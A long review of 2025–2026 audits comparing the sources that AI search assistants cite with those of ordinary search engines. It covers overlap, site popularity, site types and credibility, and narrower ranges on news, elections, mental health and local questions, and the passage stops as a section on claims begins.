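A site missing from Google's first page may simply rank lower, so Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) collected Google's top 100 results for their paper *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*. In September 2025 they ran 4,706 queries, including real Bing searches, questions people had asked a chatbot, and questions on politics, science, shopping and current trends. Of the sites cited by AI Overviews, 53% were outside Google's top ten for the query and 27% were outside the top 100.

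Query fan-out probably explains much of this. A page that ranks 150th for the user's question may rank second for one of the related searches the software runs.

Kirsten and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Perplexity's Sonar and two versions of GPT-4o, one that always searched and one that could choose whether to search. Sonar cited an average of 14 pages per query, AI Overviews and Gemini nine each, the GPT-4o version that always searched four, and the version that could choose less than one. The number also depended on the question. AI Overviews cited more than 30 pages for about 2% of queries, such as "What jobs will AI agents replace?", and two or fewer for 15%, mostly short factual queries.

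An assistant sometimes doesn't need to cite many pages. The GPT-4o version that could choose whether to search named the capitals of 249 countries and territories without searching or making a mistake. AI Overviews cited almost six pages per capital and got one wrong, giving Atlanta as the capital of the country of Georgia. But when Kirsten and colleagues entered "ricky hatton cause of death" soon after the boxer had died, the same GPT-4o version reported that he was alive.

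#### How different is different?

Several audits report very low overlap between the sites AI assistants cite and Google's results. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 1,000 requests for rankings of consumer products and services, such as smartphones, airlines and credit cards. The overlap with sites in Google's top ten (Jaccard index) was 4% for GPT-4o, 11% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 13% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 15% for Perplexity's Sonar Pro. GPT-4o shared no site with Google on more than half of the queries. In a separate test of 216 questions that compared two brands, overlap for every system except GPT-4o was three to four percentage points higher when the brands were little known, probably because fewer sites cover such brands.

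Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, collected results for 11,500 queries in December 2025. The exact pages in AI Overviews and Google's links had an average Jaccard index of 0.18. As a baseline, the researchers ran each search twice for a sample of 100 queries. The index between runs was 0.78 for Google's links and 0.66 for AI Overviews, so chance explains only a small part of the difference between AI Overviews and Google's links.

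The second baseline is Bing. On the same sample, the rank-biased overlap between Google's and Bing's links was 0.14. Google's links overlapped more with the sources cited by its AI products, averaging 0.23 for AI Overviews and 0.21 for Gemini over all queries. Switching from Google to Bing therefore changes the pages a person sees more than reading an AI Overview's sources instead of the links below it. Low overlap with Google does not by itself show that AI has changed the range of sources.

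#### Popular sites or obscure ones?

The audits disagree about whether assistants favour well-known sites. Most use Tranco, a public ranking of websites by popularity. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the median site that Google showed ranked 746th in the world.

| System | Median popularity rank of sites |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 713 |
| Google | 746 |
| Perplexity | 1,362 |
| AI Mode | 1,809 |
| Bing | 2,412 |
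| Grok | 2,507 |
| Gemini | 3,805 |
| Copilot | 3,912 |

Only Gemini and Copilot cited clearly less popular sites than both search engines. The ranking covers just 45% to 57% of each system's sites. The missing sites are presumably the least visited, so these medians provide little information about the smallest sites.

Grossman and colleagues found that 37.8% of the links in Google's ordinary search results went to the 1,000 most popular sites, compared with 36.5% of AI Overviews' citations and 27.9% of Gemini's. The gap was larger for the first source listed, which was one of these sites for 52.7% of queries on Google, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. AI Overviews and Gemini were also less likely to cite government and educational sites, even though their makers stress authority.

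Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, report the opposite for AI Overviews. They ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, covering 243 countries, and found that the overviews linked significantly more to the top 1,000 sites and less to the long tail of small ones. Their audit and that of Grossman and colleagues used different queries, dates and countries. In Grossman and colleagues' data, AI Overviews and Google's links differed by only 1.3 percentage points when all positions were counted, and a different mix of questions could easily reverse a gap of that size. The evidence therefore does not establish a shift towards either large or small sites for AI Overviews. For Gemini, both Zhang and colleagues and Grossman and colleagues found a shift towards less popular sites.

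### Fewer forums and more reference works

The results are much more consistent for types of site. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used 11,000 real Google searches from the Natural Questions collection, 1,000 for each of 11 topics, to compare Google's links, AI Overviews, and GPT-4o-mini equipped with a web search tool. The table shows the share of each system's citations or links that went to each of three types of site.

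| Type of site | Google's links | AI Overviews | GPT-4o-mini with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media and forums | 13.4% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Encyclopedias and reference works | about 10% | about 10% | 27.3% |
| News | 1.7% | 2.4% | 7.2% |

Government and institutional sites accounted for roughly 7% to 9% in all three. Google's links included Reddit for 42% of queries and Facebook for 36%, while GPT-4o-mini almost never cited either. A patient's Reddit post describing a liver biopsy could therefore appear on Google's first page, but GPT-4o-mini almost certainly would not have cited it.

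Wikipedia made up a larger share of GPT-4o-mini's citations than of Google's links, even though it appeared for fewer queries. Google linked to Wikipedia for 81% of queries, while GPT-4o-mini cited it for only 49%. But GPT-4o-mini cited a median of three sources, compared with nine or ten links on Google, so each Wikipedia citation was a much larger part of the list.

AI Overviews were closer to ordinary search than GPT-4o-mini was. Among the 100 sites that each system used most, AI Overviews and Google's links overlapped by 68%, while GPT-4o-mini overlapped by 24% with AI Overviews and 25% with Google's links. Huang and colleagues coined the term "answer bubble" for when people ask the same question but get different information depending on the system. Unlike a filter bubble, an answer bubble requires no personal data.

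Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in 300 queries about consumer electronics. They sorted sites into independent media and reviewers, brands' own sites, and social media. Google's links were 41% independent, 26% brand and 34% social. Claude's citations were 65% independent and only 1% social, while GPT-4o's were 57% independent and 8% social. The mix varied with the purpose of the query. When people were comparing products, such as the best cheap headphones, independent sites made up 59% to 86% of AI citations, while social media was the largest group on Google, at 41%. When people wanted to buy something, brands' own sites made up 52% to 68% of AI citations.

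AI search still cited forums less than ordinary search did in 2026. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April and obtained 7,583 overviews. Eleven platforms for user-generated content, including YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, supplied 14.2% of the citations but 49.9% of the links on the same results pages. The gap appeared in all 19 topic categories. YouTube was still the most-cited site in the overviews. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews used YouTube more than ordinary search did, so the gap does not hold for every platform in every sample.

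### Are the cited sites more reliable?

Even if assistants cite fewer forums, the evidence is mixed on whether their sources are more reliable than those of ordinary search. In Zhang and colleagues' data, four of the six assistants scored above Google but below Bing, which ranked highest, and Gemini scored lowest. Wikipedia, which has a middling score on the scale they used, made up 41% of Gemini's rated citations. In 62% of its responses, Gemini cited only one site with a rating.

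All eight systems leaned left on average, including Google and Bing, so the lean is not specific to AI. Gemini had the most extreme citations, with 6.4% from sites rated far left. Zhang and colleagues call Grok the least neutral because its cited sites averaged exactly zero on the political scale in only 16% of its responses. This test is demanding because citing two outlets that lean slightly in the same direction is enough to fail it. Grok and Gemini also cite few sites, which gives opposing leanings less chance to cancel out.

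Zhang and colleagues also checked every site with VirusTotal, a service that combines reports from 97 security vendors, and counted a site as unsafe if at least two vendors flagged it. The share of unsafe sites was 0.23% for Google and 0.42% for Bing. All six assistants fell within that range, so their shorter lists were no safer per site than Google's.

Xu and colleagues found that sites cited in AI Overviews were more credible on average than those on the whole first page of search results, but slightly less credible than those in the top three links. The top of the page is where people mostly look. The study used a score from 0 to 1 that combines several ratings of news sites. Sites in AI Overviews averaged 0.732, and those on the whole first page averaged 0.611. In a comparison of the top three links with the overviews for the same queries, the links averaged 0.753 and the overviews 0.736.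 About 40% of the citations and half of the links had no score.

Aral and colleagues, by contrast, used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check and found fewer high-credibility sites and more low-credibility ones in AI Overviews than in Google's links. Xu and colleagues repeated their own whole-page comparison with those ratings and still found an advantage for the overviews, so the choice of ratings cannot fully explain the disagreement. The studies also differ in their dates, their queries and how each team counted links.

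#### Easier and newer pages

Some differences have little to do with reliability. Zhang and colleagues compared 10,000 pages from AI assistants' results with 10,000 from ordinary search. The assistants' pages were easier to read, with an average school-grade level of 14.6 compared with 18.2, and had slightly more structured code. These differences were small. The two distributions never differed by more than about ten percentage points at any level of any feature. The researchers then trained models to predict whether a site appeared only in AI results or only in ordinary search. The site's popularity and its number of outgoing links were the most useful predictors, but the best model was poor at recognising sites that appeared only in ordinary search.

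Assistants also cited newer pages. In Chen and colleagues' test on consumer electronics, the median page was 62 days old for Claude, 80 for GPT-4o, 90 for Perplexity and 130 for Google. For cars, the median was between 148 and 217 days for the assistants and 493 for Google. The researchers could find a date for only 62% of Google's electronics pages and 44% of its car pages, so the true gap may differ.

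### What the answers take from their sources

A list of citations overstates the range of an answer if the model barely used some of them. Huang and colleagues measured this for 1,100 queries on each of two systems, AI Overviews and GPT-4o-mini with search. They split each answer into single claims and each cited page into passages of about 100 words. Another model then estimated the probability that a passage implied a claim. The average over all passages and claims is the page's coverage, p. For an answer with K cited pages,

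unevenness = (1/K) Σₖ |pₖ − p̄|

where p̄ is the average coverage of the pages in that answer. Suppose an overview cites a hospital, an encyclopedia and a forum thread with coverage of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. The average is 0.4, so the unevenness is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3) ÷ 3 = 0.2, and the forum is 30 percentage points below average.

The real figures for unevenness were close, at 0.177 for AI Overviews and 0.164 for GPT-4o-mini. In AI Overviews, coverage of social media and forum pages was 22 percentage points below the average for the same answers, while coverage of Wikipedia was five points above it. Government pages were slightly below average in both systems. If this is right, the overviews cited forums less than ordinary search did and also took less from the ones they cited.

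Page length may explain part of the result, since many forum posts are short and pages with fewer than 200 words of text were 18 points below average in AI Overviews. The largest shortfall Huang and colleagues report for a named site was 31 points, for Khan Academy, which teaches largely through videos. Their software read only text, so it would have missed anything an overview took from a video, and it may also have captured forum threads poorly. The researchers did not separate the effects of page length and site type, and they did not have people check the estimates. The direction of the result is plausible, but 22 points is probably too high.

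Chen and colleagues found that answers also contained things the retrieved text did not. When GPT-4o ranked popular products, 16% of the brands or models it listed were missing from every excerpt it had retrieved. When Infiniti appeared in a ranking of SUVs, it was missing from the excerpts 73% of the time, compared with only 6% for Toyota. The model evidently filled in such names from its training, although some may have appeared elsewhere on the retrieved pages, because the excerpts were short. When the researchers swapped the names of two products throughout the excerpts, items moved by an average of 2.6 places in rankings of well-known products and 4.6 places in rankings of obscure ones. Citations are therefore a better guide to the origin of an answer about a local law firm than of one about a famous car.

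#### Does searching remove the hedging?

Huang and colleagues also report that search reduces hedging by up to 60%. They counted tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps", which made up 2.5% of the words in GPT-4o-mini's answers without search, 1.5% with search and 1.0% in AI Overviews. They conclude that search removes caution but preserves confident language.

Their own counts support a milder conclusion. Words of certainty, such as "always" and "never", also fell, from 1.0% to 0.7% and 0.5%. The ratio of certain to tentative words rose from 0.39 to 0.49, so the answers did become somewhat more assertive. But the baseline model answered from memory, and a model that has just retrieved a good page has less reason to hedge. The 60% figure also compares models from two companies, which have different writing styles. The count doesn't compare answers with the articles they draw on, so it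 can't show whether an assistant turns a cautious article into a confident answer.

#### One answer instead of ten

Kirsten and colleagues studied disagreement more directly, using 209 yes-or-no questions from real chatbot conversations. They had a language model label each AI answer, and each of Google's top ten results, as yes, no or mixed. All ten results had the same label for only 16% of the questions. The assistants gave one answer each time, and only 26% of those answers were mixed.

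This suggests that a page of links shows disagreement that a single answer hides, but the 16% probably overstates the effect. The "mixed" label also included text that took no position, so nine snippets that said yes and one irrelevant snippet would count as a difference. The same audit found little loss in the breadth of topics. Google's top ten results covered 78% of the concepts that any system mentioned for a query, and the assistants covered 71% to 78%.

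The answers were also unstable. The systems changed their yes-or-no answers to 9% to 27% of questions when asked again five minutes later, even with randomness set to its minimum where possible. Over about two months, AI Overviews kept 18% of their links for the same queries, compared with 45% for ordinary search. Someone who repeats a query may therefore see more sites than a single answer shows.

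### How AI search can be broader and narrower

Aral and colleagues' audit supports a headline that AI search is narrower, and Zhang and colleagues' supports one that it is more diverse. Even one dataset can support both. Xu and colleagues' data on AI Overviews from spring 2026 contain all of the following results:

| Measure | AI Overviews | First page of results |
|---|---|---|
| Citations or links per query | 8 | about 32 |
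| Different sites over the whole period | 7,466 | 15,383 |
| Share of the five most frequent sites | 20.0% | 47.0% |
| Share of the 100 most frequent sites | 57.1% | 72.3% |

The overviews were narrower by the first two measures and less concentrated by the last two. Of the sites they cited, 29.8% did not appear on the page below. The count of 32 links per page covers every link, including those in boxes of videos and social media posts, so ordinary search looks broader per query than it would if only ten links were counted, as Kirsten and colleagues did.

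The overviews' lower concentration does not necessarily mean that they include more points of view, because this measure counts each platform as one site. An overview that replaces three Reddit threads by different people with three company websites therefore looks more diverse. On the results pages, the five most frequent sites had 47% of the links and the 11 user-generated platforms had 50%, so these are probably largely the same sites. Those platforms made up only 3.4% of the citations that the overviews added from outside the first page.

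AI Overviews give a larger share of their citations to sites outside the top 100, so small publishers may still gain from them, but only if people click on the citations. Most of the assistants tested show fewer first-hand accounts from patients or customers.

### Newer products and different habits

The companies have since replaced most of the models in these audits, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. The number of citations per answer has changed so much that the 2025 averages are out of date.

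| Data from | Audit | Average citations per AI answer | Links in ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2025 | Zhang and colleagues | 4.3 across six assistants | 10.3 |
| December 2025 | Grossman and colleagues | AI Overviews 9.2, Gemini 9.7 | 8.8 |
| March–April 2026 | Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews 8.1 | about 32 |
| June 2026 | Tannenbaum | ChatGPT 17.8, Google 12.1, Perplexity 10.0, Copilot 4.5 | not measured |
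| June–July 2026 | *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* | AI Overviews 16.7 (sites) | not measured |

Zhang and colleagues' totals imply fewer than four citations per query for ChatGPT in 2025 and about 18 for Copilot, though these may include some repeats. In Tannenbaum's snapshot a year later, ChatGPT cited more than Copilot. That test used only 15 prompts, and the queries differ between audits, so the size of the change is uncertain. Still, it is no longer safe to assume that an AI answer cites fewer pages than a results page lists. The audits from summer 2026 did not collect ordinary results for the same queries, so they cannot show whether the assistants' overall range is now wider than that of ordinary search.

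Researchers also need to test the product that people use. Huang and colleagues and Kirsten and colleagues tested the GPT models through OpenAI's programming interface, not through ChatGPT. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of mental-health queries, compared the two routes. Through the interface, gpt-5.4-mini searched the web for only half of its requests and cited 31 sites in the whole audit, while ChatGPT cited 641 in English alone. The two routes were nearly equal for Google, at 457 and 468 sites in English, and fairly close for Perplexity, at 174 and 221. The near absence of social media from GPT-4o-mini's citations may therefore be weak evidence about ChatGPT. The findings on AI Overviews do not have this weakness because the researchers collected them from Google's results pages.

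Differences between assistants can be larger than the average difference between AI and ordinary search. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that 20 sites received 70.8% of the citations from Wenxin, Baidu's assistant, but only 20.5% of those from DeepSeek. Some assistants also cited their owners' sites far more than other assistants did. Baidu's sites received 24.4% of Wenxin's citations, and ByteDance's sites received 25.9% of those from its assistant, Doubao. Both shares were about 14 times those on the other assistants tested. Grossman and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern at Google, where AI Overviews and Gemini both cited YouTube, which Google owns, more often than it appeared in Google's ordinary search results. Favouring an owner's sites can narrow the range of sources as much as favouring authoritative ones, and it has no obvious safety purpose.

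## Is the range narrower for news, elections and health?

Providers promise extra care with elections, health and breaking news, so any narrowing caused by caution should be easiest to find there. Audits from 2025 and 2026 found that a few mostly reputable news outlets and institutions receive a large share of the citations on these subjects. It is much less certain whether the range is narrower than in ordinary search, because nearly all of these audits tested only AI systems.

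Drawing results mostly from reputable sites is also different from losing viewpoints. The pages shown should disagree about a disputed council decision, but not about how to register to vote.

### News: a few outlets, mostly with good ratings

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed questions that real users asked on AI Search Arena, a platform where people compare answers from two AI search models and choose the better one. Over seven weeks from March to May 2025, the platform collected 24,069 conversations with 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The answers contained 366,087 citations, 9% of them to news outlets. The table covers only these news citations.

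| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different news outlets cited | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Share of the 20 most-cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Gini index | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| High-quality outlets | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| Left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Reuters and the Associated Press together received 35% of the news citations from OpenAI's models. Perplexity's 20 most-cited outlets received a smaller share of its citations than Google's did, but Perplexity has a higher Gini index because it cited hundreds of outlets only once or twice.

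Yang did not run the questions through ordinary search, so only a rough comparison is possible. Trielli and Diakopoulos found that twenty outlets had just over half of the appearances in Google's Top Stories in 2017. Citations from OpenAI's models were more concentrated than that, and those from the other two companies' models were much less concentrated. The comparison makes the AI models' sources look more diverse, because people used the Arena in several languages, and Chinese and Russian sites were among the most-cited outlets.

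Most citations went to outlets in the centre, but left-leaning outlets outnumbered right-leaning ones by at least 19 to 1. These figures show which outlets get cited, but they are weak evidence about which political positions reach the reader. Most of the questions were not political, and the "news outlets" include Healthline, TechRadar and the film site Screen Rant. Yang's scores reflect whether Democrats or Republicans on Twitter shared an outlet more, so a phone review counts as left-leaning if Democrats share the site more often.

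Yang cites one study that did have a baseline. Jaidka and Furniturewala (2025) sent more than 80,000 queries to Google News and to a tool that combined GPT-4o with a news database. The AI tool returned more low-quality articles than Google News and leaned slightly less to the left. The tool was the researchers' own test system, so the result may not apply to ChatGPT or AI Overviews.

#### Do people prefer better sources?

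Yang also tested whether the quality or leaning of the cited outlets affected which answer people chose, using 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the person picked a winner. Neither had a significant relationship with the choice, and people tended to prefer longer answers. A sample of this size could miss a small effect, and people may choose an answer without opening any of its links. But if a provider used such ratings to improve its product, the ratings would give it little reason to find better or more varied news sources.

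#### One outlet far ahead of the rest

In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated* (May 2026), the media researcher Rasmus Kleis Nielsen compared four AI tools with older ways of reaching news in the UK. His figures for the older routes, which were direct visits to news sites, search, aggregators and social media, date from 2017. References in the AI tools were far more concentrated than any of these routes, as measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). Nielsen warns that the data are not directly comparable, because most of the 2017 figures come from tracking real people and the AI figures come from test prompts.

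The AI data come from *AI's got news for you* (2026), a report by Roa Powell and Carsten Jung for the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank. Tobitt's *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (2026) describes their method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 100 news queries on subjects from politics to celebrities and sport, and the researchers ran them on ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews in October and November 2025. Google produced an overview for only 61 of them. Powell and Jung counted links within the text but not those at the bottom of an answer, so their figures may understate how many sources readers could click on.

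The BBC received 41% of the links to news publishers in AI Overviews and 31% in Perplexity. The Guardian received 37% in Gemini and 27% in ChatGPT. On average, the top outlet had four times as many links as the next one.

This lead explains most of Nielsen's result, because the HHI squares each outlet's share and so gives the largest one extra weight. He expresses shares as percentages, which makes the maximum 10,000, and treats 2,000 as the threshold for a highly concentrated market. The BBC's share alone adds 41² = 1,681 points for AI Overviews, while an outlet with a quarter of that share adds about 105.

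Hernandes and Corsi's 2024 audit provides a more recent baseline than Nielsen's. In Google's News tab in the UK, the ten most frequent outlets together supplied 36% of results. In the IPPR test, a single outlet supplied an average of 34% of news links. The two audits used different queries, and 100 queries is a small sample, but these limitations probably don't explain the whole gap.

Caution about quality cannot explain which outlet appeared most often. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the BBC is the UK's most trusted news source, but that it was missing from ChatGPT and Gemini after trying to block AI companies from its content. ChatGPT used the Guardian in 58% of its answers, the Telegraph in 4%, GB News in 3%, the Sun in 1% and the Daily Mail in none. The last four all lean right, so their low use could well mean a loss of viewpoints on political questions, though it matters much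 less for the questions about sport.

### Elections: from refusals to official partners

An assistant that refuses to answer an election question cites no sources. In March 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about that year's elections and had it suggest Google Search instead, according to AllSides' *Google restricts AI chatbot Gemini from answering queries on global elections* (2024). Google extended the restrictions to its other generative products, including AI Overviews, before the US presidential election, as Tom's Guide's *Google just made a major change to its AI search engine* (2024) reports. People could still use the ordinary search links, as they can when an overview is withheld.

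*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports that by September 2026, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were becoming more open to questions about the midterm elections. The two largest providers, OpenAI and Google, now rely on chosen suppliers for practical questions. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says that ChatGPT gets live vote counts from AP, and voting locations, deadlines and registration rules from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles them with state and local election officials. *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) says that Google also uses Democracy Works and AP, along with data directly from state and local governments.

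Relying on a single supplier for polling times does not reduce the range of viewpoints shown. But an error at Democracy Works could reach users of both companies' products at once, and they could not detect it by comparing the two assistants. OpenAI also links to official election sites so that people can check.

Before these partnerships went live, the assistants did not reliably send people to such sites. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (August 2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI in late 2025 and again in early 2026. The rate of factual errors fell from 8.2% to zero for ChatGPT and from 6.9% to zero for Google. But many of the correct answers were incomplete, and neither product consistently directed voters to their state's official site.

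#### Who chooses the viewpoints?

Chatbots continued to refuse to say whom to vote for. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter in Los Angeles who sent Claude a photo of her ballot and asked how to fill it in. Claude declined, but when she asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups, it gave her links to voter guides. Claude avoided making its own recommendation, but its second answer followed the political leaning in her request. A conservative who asked for conservative groups would presumably have received different guides. Makhortykh and colleagues found the same sorting by query in ordinary search.

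Not all chatbots shared Claude's caution. Just before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates.

An assistant can also show no sources because it answers from memory. Anthropic used more than 600 prompts about the midterms to test whether Claude searched the web when asked about candidates, voting procedures and polling.

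#### Official sites for procedures, news for false claims

The mix of sources depends heavily on the kind of election question. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models in June 2026 for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue study *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*. For each of ten US states, they wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions based on false or misleading claims, such as those about noncitizen voting. They asked each model every question in English and Spanish, which gave 2,400 answers.

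Most citations for the ordinary questions went to government sites, while news media were the main source for the leading questions. All six models usually refuted the false claims, and none affirmed them more than 4% of the time. If the assistants cited few pages that supported these claims, readers lost very little, because the public record already contradicted them.

Citing more sources, or different ones, did not clearly make the answers better. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the ordinary English questions, and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%, although they cited very different numbers and kinds of sources. Meta's Muse Spark often cited Facebook and Instagram, and the answers that did so were wrong about as often as its other answers.

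The preference for government sites may be weaker in the products that voters use. De la Fuente and colleagues tested five of the six models through programming interfaces. In the mental health audit *Sources of Truth*, government and public health sites received 70.6% of the English citations from an OpenAI model tested that way, but 26.4% of those from ChatGPT. The subjects and models differ, so the gap may not be the same size for elections.

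Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a much worse figure from the company Forum AI, which tested four chatbots and found that their election answers failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection" 90% of the time. That figure combines three kinds of failure, so it doesn't show how often the sources were at fault.

#### Five models and 35 Senate races

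Miyazaki and Thompson (*Inside AI's election news diet*, 2026) recorded what five models searched for as well as what they cited. On each of the 18 days before the midterms, they asked every model the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races. They collected more than 15,750 answers, or about five per model, race and day.

The models differed from the start in what they searched for. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and focused on the candidates' positions, while Grok searched for the candidates, the issues and how to vote.

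The models also cited different kinds of sites. About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government sites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either. More than half of its citations went to news, and most of the rest to Wikipedia and polls. The news outlet cited most often was AP for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the New York Times for Grok. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, more often than any site that averages polls.

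For most pairs of models, the overlap in sources was below 10%, even when both answered an identical question within a single day. Some of this is ordinary variation, since repeated answers from ChatGPT also share few sources, but the consistent differences in what the models searched for suggest that chance is not the main cause. Each model may have its own narrow range, but the models do not all draw on the same few sites. Miyazaki and Thompson tested only AI models, so their results do not show whether a page of search links would have given voters a wider choice.

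Ranking by authority can mislead when the sources include campaign sites. A candidate's site is partisan, but it is the most direct source for what the candidate promises. Suppose one answer cites both candidates' sites and the state election office, and another cites five respected news sites that report the same poll. The second answer cites more sites, probably with higher credibility scores, but only the first gives the voter the candidates' plans.

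### Mental health: ten sites with almost half of the citations

The remaining results from *Sources of Truth* are about the sources people see in consumer products. In June and July 2026, its researchers put 20 English questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and AI Overviews. One was "What are the side effects of SSRIs?" (SSRIs are a common type of antidepressant). The researchers asked each question five times as written and five times with "List your Sources." at the end.

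The ten most-cited sites received 43.6% of all English citations. By product, the figure was 52.0% for ChatGPT, 50.2% for Perplexity and 43.4% for AI Overviews. In Xu and colleagues' audit of trending searches on all subjects, the five most frequent sites received 20.0% of the AI Overviews citations. Health citations therefore look more concentrated, partly because of the study design. Twenty questions on one subject, each asked ten times per product, will lead to the same sites more often than thousands of unrelated searches. The health audit also counted everything under nih.gov, including PubMed, as one site.

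The researchers did not collect ordinary search results. Google might have shown the same few institutions for these questions, or even fewer.

Much of the concentration is in sites that most doctors would accept. Government sites and commercial health sites each received 22.6% of the English citations, academic sources 21.6%, charities and advocacy groups 13.3%, and nonprofit hospitals 11.6%. The mix also suited some questions well. Academic sources received 56.9% of the citations for questions about whether a treatment works, and charities and government sites together received about three quarters of the citations for questions about crisis services.

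Commercial sites such as drugs.com and GoodRx received 33.7% of the citations for medication questions, their largest share for any kind of question. This fits the idea of caution less well, because a publisher's financial interests are likely to matter most for these questions. A strong preference for independent authority should have given commercial sites a smaller share here than elsewhere.

Social media, forums and video sites received 3.0% of the citations. In AI Overviews the share was 8.2%, but nearly all of it went to YouTube. Someone who wants to know what it's like to take an SSRI would therefore find few posts by other patients among the links. The audit can't show whether disagreements among experts were also missing, because the researchers classified pages by publisher, not by content.

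A few citations were absurd. An answer about anxiety medication cited Wikipedia's article on mayonnaise alongside a dozen links to the Mayo Clinic, and one about diagnosing depression cited a fragrance company whose name includes DSM, the abbreviation for the standard psychiatric manual. The researchers found no harmful page of this kind, but warn that someone could plant one under a name similar to a trusted institution's. An attacker has fewer names to imitate when the list of trusted names is short.

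#### Asking for the sources

Adding "List your Sources." did very little to widen the range of sources. The average number of citations rose from 16.6 to 19.9, almost entirely because ChatGPT's rose from 27.3 to 37.2. No type of source gained or lost more than 2.1 percentage points, and government sites gained the most. The extra citations are still useful for checking an answer, but a user who wanted to find a dissenting expert would have to ask for one.

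Asking for sources can matter more when a model would not otherwise search. Through OpenAI's API, gpt-5.4-mini searched the web for 12.1% of plain questions and 88.4% of questions that asked for sources.

#### Other languages

The researchers also asked three of the questions in Spanish, Japanese, Ukrainian, Hindi, Nepali and Twi, a language of Ghana. Answers in these languages averaged 9.2 citations, compared with 12.3 for the same questions in English. Much of the gap came from answers with no citations. ChatGPT cited nothing in 33% of its Twi answers and 23% of its Japanese ones, and AI Overviews cited nothing in 30% of its Hindi ones. Perplexity cited about nine or ten pages in every language.

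People who asked in Spanish often got citations to another country's institutions. Only 11.3% of the citations led to national domains of Spanish-speaking countries, and many of the others led to Spanish-language pages on US government sites. Those pages are of limited use to someone in Bogotá who needs a local crisis line, even if they are accurate. The researchers were all in the United States, which probably increased the share of American sites, so users in Colombia might get better results.

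Language also affected quality in the election study. De la Fuente and colleagues judged 71% of answers to the ordinary English questions accurate and complete, but only 55% of those in Spanish.

### Local questions: councils and police on their own work

For local news in the UK, the preference for official bodies is very strong. Waugh (2026), in *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources*, reports a test by Searchable, which sells services to make businesses more visible in AI answers and so has a commercial interest in showing publishers that assistants overlook them. Its researchers asked five assistants 20 questions about each of 100 towns and cities, on subjects such as crime, housing, roads and council decisions. The 30,000 prompts produced 244,725 citations.

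ChatGPT used council or government sources for 81.3% of questions and local news for only 0.9%. The 0.9% figure probably covers a narrower set of questions, such as those on council business, because Waugh also reports that ChatGPT cited local newspapers at a rate of 21.2% on local queries, just above the 18.8% for national newspapers. Wales Online, in 18th place, was the only local title among ChatGPT's 20 most-cited news sources. Across the assistants, police websites appeared in 95.9% of answers about crime.

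Here a preference for reliable sources is most likely to remove a viewpoint. A council's website is the best source for what the council decided. If it decided to close a library, the site will give the date and the official reasons, but probably not residents' arguments against the closure. A local newspaper would normally report both. Similarly, a police force can give accurate crime figures without mentioning complaints about how it handled the cases.

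Counting sites would not reveal this loss. Searchable's citations went to about 10,000 different websites, partly because the 100 places have many different councils and police forces. Sources can therefore be diverse across all the places combined even if each resident mostly reads what the local authorities publish about themselves.

Local newspapers also did badly before official sites became so prominent. In an early test of ChatGPT's search feature, a writer for Poynter (2024) asked what was happening in St. Petersburg, Orlando and Miami. The answers linked to the New York Post, The Sun, People magazine and two property blogs, but not to Florida's largest newspapers. Nechushtai and colleagues found in 2019 that local outlets rarely did well on Google either. Searchable tested only AI assistants, so its results cannot show whether they made the problem worse. Kerche and colleagues compared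 search engines with language models in Latin America and found that the search engines used more local news.

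## Do AI answers contain fewer claims and viewpoints than a page of search results?

Researchers have to examine the text of an answer to tell whether it left out the residents who oppose a library closure, or the specialist who thinks the ALT limit is too high, because counting websites can't show this. In the largest study of claims, ordinary search results contained a wider range than the answers of any language model tested. The evidence on viewpoints is more scattered and comes mostly from tests of retrieval software and audits of AI answers to debate questions.

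### Seventy million claims

Wright and colleagues tested 27 language models from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Alibaba, released between late 2022 and 2025. The prompts covered 155 topics, including general subjects such as democracy and free speech, as well as historical events and public figures from 12 countries. Every model answered each prompt twice, once from memory and once with text retrieved from the web. The researchers split the resulting 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims.

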